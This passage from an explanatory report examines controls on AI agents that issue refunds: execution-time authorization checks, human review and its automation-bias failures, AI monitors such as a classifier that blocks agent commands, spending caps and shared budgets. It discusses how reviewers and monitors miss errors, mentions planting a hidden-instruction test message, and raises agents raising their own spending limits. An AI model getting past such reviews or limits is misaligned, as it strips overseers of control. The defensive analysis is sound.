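| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
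| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The stronger models obeyed the rule almost perfectly when someone told them about the change, but most did much worse when they had to look for it. GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception, checking the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused to answer some requests.

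The retailer can apply this result by sending the agent a notice whenever an employee changes an order with a pending refund. But a notice can't replace the final check, because the order may change after the model's last turn. Santos-Grueiro shows this with LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. Its approval feature shows a reviewer the proposed action and carries it out once approved, without checking again whether anything has changed. In 23 runs where something did change, LangChain carried out all 28 proposed actions without valid authorization. In matching runs, an added check at execution refused all 28. A more careful model would have made no difference, because the model had no turn between the change and the action.

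Approving several actions together can cause the same problem without any outside change. In another LangChain test, all five models proposed two changes to the same ticket, and the reviewer approved both based on its original state. After the first change, the ticket no longer matched what the reviewer had seen, but LangChain applied the second change anyway. The retailer would face this problem if a manager approved refunds for the desk and the chair together. The gate should check the order again between the two refunds.

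Checking at the last moment adds too little delay for a customer to notice after a two-minute review. Santos-Grueiro's full set of checks took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler authorization check, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

The harder problem is that the approval and the money are usually in different systems. Santos-Grueiro proposes a single-use pass that names the exact action and soon expires. The approval system issues the pass, and the receiving system uses it up in the same step that makes the change. The short lifetime matters because an unused pass still works until it expires, even if the manager withdraws her approval. Blackburn and colleagues propose a similar pass for payments but acknowledge that not all existing bank and card interfaces accept such credentials. Where they don't, the next best option is a gate that makes its final check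 immediately before it submits the payment.

### How much review the retailer can afford

Suppose a review takes two minutes, twice the time assumed for checking and posting a draft, because the reviewer also opens the evidence. At $25 an hour, each review costs about 83 cents.

| Refunds reviewed | Reviews a day | Staff time | Cost a day | Share of money refunded | Value of wrong refunds among them |
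|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 20 hours | $500 | 100% | $270 |
| $100 or more | 30 | 1 hour | $25 | 37% | $99 |
| Above $500 | 6 | 12 minutes | $5 | 19% | $51 |

Reviewing every refund would cost $500 a day and prevent at most $270 of losses. Reviewing only the 30 refunds of $100 or more would take one hour, cost $25 and prevent up to $99 of losses. Reviewing the other 570 would cost $475 and prevent at most $171.

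The break-even amount is the cost of a review divided by the chance that the review prevents a wrong refund. If 1% of refunds are wrong and reviewers catch every one, that is $0.83 ÷ 0.01, or about $83. If they catch only half, it rises to about $167. At that error rate, a $100 threshold is sensible only if reviewers are fairly accurate. A higher error rate lowers the break-even amount. While a new agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, refunds above about $17 are worth reviewing, again assuming that reviewers catch every error.

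This calculation treats errors as independent. A $100 threshold gives no protection against a software fault that makes every small refund wrong, or against a dishonest customer who splits a large claim into smaller ones. The retailer needs limits on refund totals to address both problems, because it could not afford enough review to catch them.

Some of the daily hour of review work also builds up outside working hours. If refund requests arrive evenly around the clock and the reviewers work from 9:00 to 17:00, 20 of the 30 daily requests arrive while nobody is there. By Monday morning, 80 requests are waiting, and one reviewer working alone needs 2 hours and 40 minutes to answer them all.

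### When nobody answers

An approval gate must block an action when nobody responds to the request, because otherwise it only notifies people of the action. AWS recommends a time limit on every request. When the limit passes, the system should try a second reviewer or a manager, and block the action if nobody responds. Sequence automatically denies a transfer after 24 hours without an answer, and Stripe lets requests expire after 14 days.

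Fourteen days is too long for a refund request to wait for approval. By then the customer may have disputed the payment, and the other facts behind the request are more likely to have changed.

If the limit is as short as 24 hours, a request that arrives on Saturday afternoon expires before anyone returns on Monday. Of the 80 refunds that build up over the retailer's weekend, 50 would expire before anyone saw them. At a 1% error rate, almost all of those 50 would be refunds owed to customers.

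The retailer should therefore count the time limit in working hours and send expired requests to an employee as open cases, since the customer's claim is still unresolved. It could remind the first reviewer after one hour, ask a second after three, and let the approval request expire after eight. Stripe sends the retailer's software a separate message when a request expires, so the software can open the case automatically even for requests held in Stripe's gate.

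Stripe reports approval and completion separately because an approved action can still fail, so the agent should not tell the customer that the refund went through until Stripe reports completion. If the customer writes again in the meantime, the agent should look up the pending request before proposing another refund, or the reviewer may find two requests for the same refund.

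## Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

An approval gate prevents a wrong refund only if the reviewer notices the mistake. With 30 reviews a day and a 1% error rate, the retailer's reviewers see about one wrong refund every three days, among roughly 100 requests. The reviews cost $25 a day and could save at most $99, so they pay for themselves only if the reviewers catch at least a quarter of the wrong refunds by value. Reviewers may not manage even that, since staff at one of the world's largest banks have approved far bigger mistakes.

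### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*), but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, the entire outstanding principal.

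*Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, explains how Citibank mistakenly sent out the principal of Revlon's loan. In Citibank's software, the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then direct the principal to an internal account. By default, the software sent payments to outside parties. Keeping the principal inside the bank required changing three fields, and the employee who entered the payment changed only the one labeled "principal".

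Citibank required three people to approve such a payment. One employee entered it, his team manager checked it, and a senior manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that changing the one field was enough, so each could have read the screen carefully and still approved the payment. A preview computed from the finished instruction would have shown $894 million leaving the bank, which any of them could have recognized as wrong.

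Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). They had a strong reason to refuse, because returning the money meant exchanging cash for a loan that was trading at 20% to 30% of face value due to Revlon's poor financial health.

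In February 2021 a trial court ruled for the lenders. It relied on a New York rule called discharge for value, which in some circumstances lets a creditor keep money paid by mistake toward a real debt. The Second Circuit overturned that ruling in September 2022 and sent the case back. It held that the rule did not protect the lenders, because they had notice of the mistake and the loan was not due for another three years. Citibank needed more than two years of litigation to win the appeal, so the payment was destructive in the sense used here.

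### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) traces the error to a backup screen that staff rarely used. A sanctions filter had blocked four payments totaling $280 to an account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on the backup screen. The amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee did not delete.

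A second employee checked the entry and also missed the error. About 90 minutes after the credit was posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later. No money left Citigroup. A spokesperson told Lake that the bank could not have executed a payment of that size and that its other controls would have stopped any money from leaving.

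The employee who caught the error was looking at account balances rather than the payment form. That explains the catch better than greater diligence does, since nothing suggests the others were careless.

Neither case involved an AI agent. Both became news because review failed, whereas wrong payments that reviewers refuse rarely make the news, so the cases are good evidence of how review fails but not of how often. According to Gandel and Franklin, Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, but these counts don't include the errors that reviewers stopped.

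### What an approval rate reveals

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly everything it asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

These figures don't prove that users are inattentive, because most of the requests may have been sound. At the retailer, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of refunds and one who never read anything would approve 100%, a difference of nine refusals in a month's 900 requests. Similarly, hospital doctors dismiss many drug warnings, but a dismissal is a mistake only if the warning mattered for that patient.

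Other behavior gives stronger grounds for suspicion. Anthropic found that in June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent's actions to go ahead automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. (Some reports had both problems.)

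A retailer can stop employees from turning off the approval gate by letting only administrators change the approval rules. But employees can still click "approve" without reading the request, and the retailer can detect this only by testing them with requests that contain known errors.

### Experiments with known errors

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) blocked the command.

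Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like fatigue, but some of it may arise because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing these prompts with auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether to block each command. That model blocked 89% of the same commands.

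As in refund review, the error in the test was rare and came without warning among many sound requests. But a refund is easier to understand than a shell command, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. The prompts also interrupted the testers' work, whereas reviewing requests is a refund reviewer's job.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used requests closer to customer service. People from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions they reviewed (40%).

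Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Excluding that action, the share falls to 32%. The participants were also deciding what they wanted for themselves, whereas an employee checks a refund against the shop's policy. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so the participants had far more reason to be alert than someone who sees one wrong refund in 100.

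Programmers did worse when they had to find the error themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%.

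*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes interviews with developers, some of whom treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Refund reviewers may well make the same mistake when a preview reads "Rule violations: none".

Participants in the programming experiment were also poor judges of their own work. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would reveal little. Time spent was a better indicator, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

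The next table applies each catch rate to the retailer's $99 of wrong refunds a day, assuming that reviewers catch large and small errors equally often. Reviewing costs $25.

| Experiment | People | Share of wrong actions caught | Value saved a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | 1,053 | 14% | $13 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 36 | 39% | $39 |
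| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 60% | $59 |

None of these rates predicts how often reviewers will catch wrong refunds, so the retailer has to measure its own reviewers. Comparing a $200 request with the price of a chair is easier than finding a defect in code, so a trained employee with good evidence could do better than 60%. But wrong refunds are rare, which tends to lower the rate, and at the lowest of these rates the retailer's gate would be a waste of money.

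### Why reviewers stop looking

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing the evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the concern to Bainbridge's essay on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Later research found that reliable automation makes people monitor it less.

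At the retailer, employees used to handle 600 refunds a day and now see 30. A new employee may never have handled a small refund from start to finish. The retailer should recheck a random sample from scratch anyway to measure errors, and doing so would give reviewers some of that practice.

Checking less can also be a sensible choice. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment, and several described checking less once the system had proved reliable or when little was at stake. If the agent is right 99 times in 100, a quick approval is nearly always correct. The reviewer saves two minutes each time, but the retailer bears the loss when the agent is wrong.

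### Two reviewers

A second reviewer helps by catching mistakes that the first one missed. The pair's miss rate is the first reviewer's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the cases that the first missed. If each reviewer misses 40% of wrong refunds and their errors are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the second reviewer misses everything the first one misses, the pair still misses 40%.

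Reviewers tend to miss the same errors even when they never speak to each other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of the wrong refunds are obvious and each of two reviewers misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and each misses 70%. Each reviewer misses 40% overall. Together they miss 1% of the obvious errors and 49% of the subtle ones, which averages 25%.

Anthropic's figures show an overlap between human and model errors. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' errors had been independent of the model's, the testers would have blocked about 16 of those 116. They blocked six, a shortfall that chance alone would rarely produce. The commands that the model wrongly allowed probably looked harmless to people as well.

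Citibank's three approvers had a more serious problem, because they all held the same mistaken belief about the software. A fourth approver with the same training would probably not have helped. The employee who caught the $81 trillion credit had different information, and a retailer can deliberately give its reviewers different information too. One reviewer could check the photo and the return policy, while another checks the order history and recent refunds to the same customer. The second reviewer should not see that the first has approved, since that gives her a reason to check less carefully.

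An AI model can act as the second reviewer, but it needs similar separation from the agent. The reviewing model in Anthropic's auto mode sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewing model to a bad decision. A retailer would have to go further, because its user is a customer who wants money. Its second model should rely mainly on the shop's own records.

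Even when the reviewers' mistakes are independent, a second review is worth its cost only for large refunds. Reviewing all 30 requests again would reduce the miss rate from 40% to 16%, but it would cost another $25 a day and save about $24. Reviewing only the six refunds above $500 again would cost $5 and save about $12. If the reviewers' mistakes partly overlap, as in the earlier example, it would save about $8, which still covers the cost.

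### Fewer requests and shorter shifts

Fewer permission prompts save time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that Claude Code needs 84% fewer of them when it can run commands freely inside an isolated environment.

It is much less clear whether people then examine the remaining prompts more carefully. For a second group in Yan's experiment, an AI model handled the safe actions, so participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the people who saw all 18 prompts. A third group set rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts and approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them.

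People who chose "never" had already blocked some actions automatically, so the remaining prompts went to more permissive people. This cannot explain the whole difference, because even counting the automatic blocks, the group with rules stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action. Yan added some members of the rules group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison a little.

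Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely. That is plausible, but users may also reject harmless plans because they prefer another approach. Reviewing only 30 refunds a day saves the retailer money, but it may not make reviewers more careful.

The evidence for limiting shifts is just as mixed. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% supports a limit. But participants in the programming experiment caught more defects in the second half of the session than in the first, even though their physical signs of alertness declined. Seeing their results at the halfway point may have outweighed any tiredness.

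The retailer could adopt a limit with little difficulty. Reviews take only an hour on an ordinary day, and if three people share Monday's backlog of 80 requests, each spends less than an hour on it.

### Planted test cases

The retailer could adapt Anthropic's method by adding one invented wrong refund to the queue each day. The gate secretly marks it as a test and doesn't act on the reviewer's answer, so no money moves. The extra review takes two minutes and costs 83 cents.

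Planted cases make it possible to measure how often reviewers miss errors. About nine real refunds a month are wrong, and nobody knows which ones unless someone finds the errors later. If the reviewers miss 12 of 30 planted cases in a month, their true miss rate is probably between about 25% and 58%. After three months at the same rate, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%, which is precise enough to tell whether the reviews are worth their cost.

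Tests may also improve reviewers' performance, since they raise the share of wrong requests from 1% to about 4% and give reviewers a reason to look for them. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. But they had also had more practice by then, and the experiment had no comparison group without feedback.

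The effect of a single warning may fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and across all the tasks an earlier visible failure made no difference, but the pattern suggests that daily tests would work better than annual training.

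The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Catch rates for the hidden defects ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a retailer that plants only absurd refunds will overestimate how many mistakes its reviewers catch. It should also plant a refund for the desk when the photo shows the chair, a second refund under another order number, and a customer message with a hidden instruction. Reviewers should know that the retailer runs these tests, and should learn soon after each one which errors they missed.

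### Making the reviewer think first

Some designs, called "cognitive forcing functions", make the reviewer work on the problem before she can accept the machine's answer. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier research on these designs but did not test one. Anthropic and Yan did not test one either, so the case for using them on refunds rests mostly on reasoning.

The simplest check is to make the reviewer type a reason for each approval, but she can type "item damaged" 30 times a day without opening a photo. In the programming experiment, participants who caught a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. It is better to ask the reviewer a question she can answer only from the evidence, such as "Which item does the photo show?"

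A stronger version hides the agent's recommendation, as in shadow operation. The reviewer enters the refund she would give, and the gate holds the agent's refund if the two figures differ. If someone had asked Citibank's approvers how much money should leave the bank, they would have answered about $7.8 million. Comparing that figure with the finished instruction would have exposed the error.

Reviewing refunds with the agent's recommendation hidden takes longer. Each review would take five minutes, as long as handling the refund without an agent, so 30 reviews would cost $62.50 a day instead of $25. To justify the extra cost over ordinary reviewers who catch 60% of errors, these reviewers would have to catch about 98%. For the six refunds above $500, they would have to catch about 75%, which is more realistic. The retailer should therefore hide the recommendation only for refunds above $500.

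### Blaming the reviewer

A reviewer can catch only the errors that are visible in the request. If the gate does not show that the warehouse has already sent a replacement chair, the request will look correct however carefully she reads it. Punishing her for the loss will not add the missing information to later requests.

Blame may well change a reviewer's behavior. She can protect herself by refusing anything slightly unusual. If she refuses one request in ten and cannot tell which are wrong, she will turn down 100 refunds in about a month, 99 of them owed to customers. She may also hide doubts about past approvals that the retailer needs to hear while it can still contain the damage. None of the three experiments tested the effect of blame, so its size is unknown.

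To distinguish the two kinds of miss, the gate should save exactly what the reviewer saw. After each loss, someone who did not handle the case can check whether the saved screen contained enough to reveal the error. If it did, the reviewer needs feedback or training. Otherwise, the retailer has to change the screen, as Citigroup had reason to do with an amount field that started with 15 zeros.

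## Limits on amount and rate

The retailer's 570 daily refunds under $100 don't go through the approval gate, and a fault could make the agent issue thousands more. A velocity limit stops the agent when the number or total value of its refunds within a period gets too high, even if each refund looks normal.

Velocity limits are easy to confuse with other controls on spending:

| Control | Example | What still gets through |
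|---|---|---|
| Velocity limit | At most $2,100 of small refunds an hour | Errors that stay within the limit |
| Per-transaction cap | No single refund above $2,000 | Any number of smaller refunds |
| Budget | $300 for one customer's case, however long it takes | Any number of cases |
| Fraud score | A number that estimates how suspicious a payment looks | A flood of payments that each look normal |

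A per-transaction cap needs only the amount in the request. A velocity limit also needs a record of earlier actions, which makes it harder to build. For blockchain payments, Zhang and colleagues likewise separate limits on one transaction from policies that depend on history. A budget also needs a running total but, unlike a velocity limit, doesn't refill over time.

A fraud score estimates risk but does not limit losses. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide to payment cards for companies to give their agents, describes a risk score that comes with each attempted purchase. The company can weigh the score alongside other signs, such as whether the billing address matches. These checks may expose a dishonest seller, but 1,000 ordinary-looking purchases could all receive low scores.

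### Fixed windows, rolling windows and token buckets

Suppose the retailer caps the total of refunds under $100 at $2,100 an hour. These refunds average $17,100 a day, or about $712 an hour, so the cap is roughly three times the hourly average. The software can measure the hour in several ways.

With fixed windows, the total resets to zero at the start of each clock hour. The software stores only one number, but a fault could cause refunds of $2,100 at 10:59 and another $2,100 at 11:00.

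A rolling window covers the past 60 minutes. A refund issued at 10:59 counts until 11:59, so the count doesn't reset at 11:00. The software has to store the time and amount of every recent refund, which is easy at 24 refunds an hour.

A token bucket is an allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. If the retailer's bucket holds $2,100 and refills at $35 a minute, the agent can spend the whole $2,100 at once and then issue about one average-sized refund a minute. Under a rolling window, an agent that spent $2,100 within a few seconds could issue nothing for the next hour. The bucket therefore lets honest customers get refunds sooner after a short burst, but it also keeps paying out if the fault continues.

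### The most a fault can cost

Let *V* be the cap, *W* the length of the window and *T* the time that a fault lasts. Under a rolling window, no period of length *W* can contain more than *V* in refunds. The fault fits into *T*/*W* such periods, rounded up, so it can cost at most:

*V* × ⌈*T*/*W*⌉

Under fixed windows, a fault can start partway through a window and so overlap one extra window. This raises the limit on the loss to *V* × (⌈*T*/*W*⌉ + 1), where the brackets mean "rounded up". For a bucket that holds *B* and refills at a rate *r*, the limit is *B* + *rT*.

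Now suppose a software fault issues one refund a second, each for a cent less than $100, so that none needs approval. In 20 minutes it issues 1,200 refunds, worth about $120,000. The table shows the most that this fault could cost under each kind of limit:

| Length of fault | No cap | Rolling window | Fixed windows | Token bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $120,000 | $2,100 | $4,200 | $2,800 |
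| 90 minutes | $540,000 | $4,200 | $6,300 | $5,250 |
| 6 hours | $2,160,000 | $12,600 | $14,700 | $14,700 |

Correct refunds also count toward the cap, so the actual loss is usually smaller. If the agent had issued $712 of correct refunds in the previous hour, a fault could cause only about $1,388 in incorrect refunds before a rolling-window cap stopped it.

The bound grows with *T*, so it also depends on how quickly someone can stop the agent. Over a whole day, an hourly cap of $2,100 allows $50,400, almost three times the usual value of small refunds. The retailer should therefore keep the hourly cap to limit sudden bursts and add a daily cap, perhaps $25,000, in case a fault continues overnight.

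### Splitting a large refund

An $850 refund would normally go to a reviewer. A dishonest customer could instead complain about one item at a time, and the agent might issue nine refunds of about $94 each. Each refund is below the $100 threshold for review, and together they use less than half of the company's hourly cap, so neither rule stops them.

A cap on each customer's total refunds can catch a series of small claims. Suppose the retailer allows $200 per customer in any 30 days without review. Two refunds totaling $189 go through, and a third that would exceed the cap goes to a person, who can see the pattern of requests before deciding on the rest. The gate should hold the third refund rather than refuse it, because a customer whose delivery was damaged in transit may have many broken items.

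The customer could get around this cap by opening several accounts. The retailer sends refunds back to the original payment method, so keeping a second total for each card would catch someone who uses the same card on every account. Someone with nine cards could still avoid both limits, as could someone who spread the claims over a year.

Each way of counting covers a different gap:

| Total kept for | Example | What it catches |
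|---|---|---|
| Each customer | $200 in 30 days | One large claim split into small ones |
| Each payee | $200 in 30 days to one card | One person using several customer accounts |
| Each agent | $1,000 an hour | One faulty agent using up the whole company's allowance |
| The whole company | $2,100 an hour | Many agents that each stay within their own limit |

Only the company-wide total limits what the company can lose. Five agents with separate caps of $1,000 an hour could refund $5,000 between them.

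The retailer should limit both the number of refunds and their total value. At an average of $30 per refund, a cap of $2,100 corresponds to 70 refunds. With only the value cap, the agent could issue 2,100 refunds of $1 each and confuse as many as 2,100 customers. If the retailer capped only the count, at 70, refunds could total almost $7,000, because each one could be just under $100.

Stripe's approval rules can limit the number of refunds. Since only one rule can apply to refunds, the retailer would combine two conditions with "or" to hold any agent refund of $100 or more and any refund beyond the 70th in an hour. The rate condition counts requests, not dollars, so the gateway still has to track the total value refunded.

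### Limits on company cards

A company may also give an agent a payment card. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, the company can limit spending per purchase or over a period such as a week or month, and can apply a limit only to purchases from certain types of business. Stripe limits new cards to $500 a day if the company sets no limit, and caps each purchase at $10,000. The company can ask support to remove either default.

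In Stripe, a spending limit can apply to one card or to all of a cardholder's cards. The limit carries over when Stripe replaces a card, so an agent can't get a fresh allowance by reporting its card lost.

Stripe's two guides describe the period for a spending limit differently. *Issuing for agents* calls it "rolling", but according to *Issuing spending controls*, every date-based interval starts at midnight UTC. The second description is more specific, so a company should plan for fixed periods. With a limit of $500 a day, an agent could spend $500 just before midnight UTC (7 p.m. in New York in winter) and another $500 just after.

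Spending can also exceed the limit. Stripe adds up spending on a "best-effort" basis, with a delay of up to 30 seconds, and sellers can add tips and fees later. If an agent made one $100 purchase a second, it could spend $3,000 over its limit during a 30-second delay.

A company can add its own check through Stripe's real-time authorizations, which send each purchase to the company's software to approve or decline. Stripe suggests using this to flag an agent that attempts an unusual number of purchases in a short time. By default, the software has two seconds to answer. If it doesn't answer in time, the card's ordinary rules apply. The card therefore needs a sensible limit too, in case the company's software is down when an agent goes wrong.

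The agent must not be able to raise its own limit. Stripe's guide suggests that agents could track a card's spending and request a bigger budget. The software interface that reads a card can also change its limits, so the retailer should let the agent make the request but not give the agent's key permission to update cards.

### Limits on instant payments

The US Federal Reserve raised the maximum customer payment on FedNow, its instant-payment system, from $1 million to $10 million on 12 November 2025 (Federal Reserve Financial Services, *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases*, 2025). Banks can set lower limits for themselves.

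FedNow also has velocity limits, called account activity thresholds. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' operating procedures (2026), a sending bank can have FedNow reject payments from an account once their number or total value within a chosen period exceeds a threshold. Corporate One, a financial institution that serves credit unions, told its members that they could set up to 25 such criteria. A bank can give an established business a higher threshold than a household, as Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service announces new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* explains.

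FedNow applies default thresholds, but they are far too high to protect a small company. Kazmi (2025), in *News Update*, a note from the payments software company Alacriti, lists the defaults as $1 million in 24 hours for consumers and $10 million for businesses and governments. The figures are from August 2025, and the Federal Reserve publishes the detailed rules only to participating banks. At $10 million, the retailer's agent could send about 370 times its normal daily refunds before FedNow rejected anything. The retailer would have to ask its bank for a lower threshold and also keep its own limit.

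FedNow's thresholds also fail open, so a payment can go through when the check does not work. Each check has a time limit because FedNow has to finish the payment within seconds. If the check takes too long, FedNow skips it, logs a warning and continues with the payment. The bank can find the warning afterwards, but the payment may already have settled.

The retailer can make the opposite choice for refunds. If the gateway cannot reach the database that holds the running total, it should queue refunds until it can. A customer who expects her money in 5 to 10 business days will hardly notice a ten-minute delay.

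### Limits on agent wallets

Companies that sell digital wallets for agents offer similar limits on stablecoin payments. Circle, which issues the USDC stablecoin, lets the owner of an agent wallet cap each transfer and the total sent over a rolling day, week and month. Each cap must be at least as high as the one before it. In Circle's example, the caps are $100, $500, $2,000 and $5,000. An agent that spent $500 a day would reach the weekly cap after four days, so the longer caps stop it from spending the daily maximum indefinitely.

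If the agent gives another party permission to move tokens later, Circle immediately counts the full amount against the agent's cap, so the agent can't authorize more than the cap allows. The owner can apply one limit across all the blockchains of a given type that Circle supports, so the agent can't get a fresh limit by switching between them.

The wallets differ in who can change a limit. Circle emails a one-time code to confirm each change, which gives little protection if the agent can read that mailbox. Coinbase lets only the person raise the limits, through the wallet's interface. Cobo fixes the limits when the agreement between the owner and the agent takes effect.

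Coinbase limits spending per payment and per session, but not per day. This suits a person who starts a session for one task. A business whose software opens sessions automatically also needs a daily cap, because its total risk is the session limit multiplied by the number of sessions.

### Simultaneous refunds

Busy shops run several copies of an agent at once. Suppose 20 copies share the retailer's hourly cap, and $50 of it remains. All 20 check the total at the same moment, and each issues a $45 refund because that amount is within the cap. Together they refund $900, which is $850 over the cap, because each copy checked the total before the others had updated it.

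Blackburn and colleagues describe the same weakness in ordinary payment systems, where two requests can both read a balance before either reduces it. Their design prevents this with an atomic reservation, which checks the remaining amount and sets part of it aside in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

For each refund, the retailer's gateway would send its database a single command, "subtract $45 if at least $45 remains". The first worker's command would succeed and leave $5. The other 19 would fail, and their refunds would wait in the queue.

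The gateway has to reserve the money before it sends the refund. If the payment processor rejects the refund, the gateway returns the $45 to the shared allowance. If the connection drops before the gateway receives a response, it should keep the $45 reserved until it can confirm whether the refund went through. Releasing the money before then could let another worker spend it while the first refund goes through.

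Reservations work only for refunds that are counted in the same total. Refunds that an employee issues on Stripe's website don't reduce the gateway's allowance, so the gateway should regularly compare its total with Stripe's list of refunds.

### Several agents with one budget

A company may divide one case among several agents. Suppose the retailer gives a coordinating agent $300 to settle a complaint, and that agent passes work to a refund agent and to another that orders replacements. If the software gives each of the three a budget of $300, they could spend $900 in total.

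*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that splits the budget instead. When an agent hands over work, it also hands over part of its budget, and the library subtracts that amount from what the agent has left. If the coordinator gives $120 of its $300 to the refund agent and $100 to the replacement agent, it keeps $80. However many times the agents divide the money, the parts still add up to $300. An agent with a limited budget also can't create a helper with an unlimited one.

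Concordat applies the same rule to tool calls and to the amount of text the model processes. The paper's sample refund agent can make at most ten tool calls, which would stop it from repeating a failed request indefinitely.

An early version of the library, 0.0.3, accepted negative amounts, so a coordinator with $300 could hand a helper minus $100 and end up with $400. The part that runs the model also ignored a dollar budget that had reached zero. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4. The retailer should test its own limits with negative amounts, zero and missing values.

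Concordat itself counts tool calls and text, but it doesn't have the prices of the AI models, so the shop's code has to subtract dollar amounts from the budget. If the shop uses the dollar budget to limit refunds, its code must subtract each refund too. Sikaroudi's experiments tested whether agents waited for a customer's confirmation, not whether the budgets held, so the case for splitting rests on the arithmetic.

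If the limit is split between agents, the refund agent may run out of money while the replacement agent still has $100 it doesn't need. A shared total with atomic reservations avoids this, but every agent must be able to reach the same database. The shared total is simpler when all the agents work through one gateway, while splitting suits agents that run on separate systems.

### When a limit stops correct refunds

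An hour at four times the average rate would bring $2,850 of small refunds, which is $750 over the cap. About 70 customers would get their refunds on time and 25 would wait, even if every claim was correct.

How long customers wait depends on what the gateway does with the extra refunds. Suppose refunds arrive evenly within that hour, demand then returns to normal, and the gateway sends each held refund as soon as the rolling window has room. The agent reaches the cap after about 39 minutes, and no customer waits longer than about 16 minutes. If the gateway instead sends all 25 refunds to reviewers, the reviews take 50 minutes of staff time, and if this happens on a Saturday evening, the customers wait until Monday.

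Automatic release is therefore the better default for small refunds. It doesn't weaken the bound on loss, because released refunds still count toward the cap. But a fault can keep paying out each hour, so the gateway should alert someone when the agent reaches the limit. Stripe suggests warning a cardholder at a point such as 80% of the budget. For the retailer, that is $1,680, which the agent would reach about 12 minutes before the cap in the busy hour. If a fault issued a refund every second, the warning would come only four seconds before the cap, too late to help.

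Raising the cap to $2,850 would allow all the transactions in the busy hour, but a 20-minute fault could then cost $750 more. That is a reasonable trade if busy hours are common and such faults are rare.

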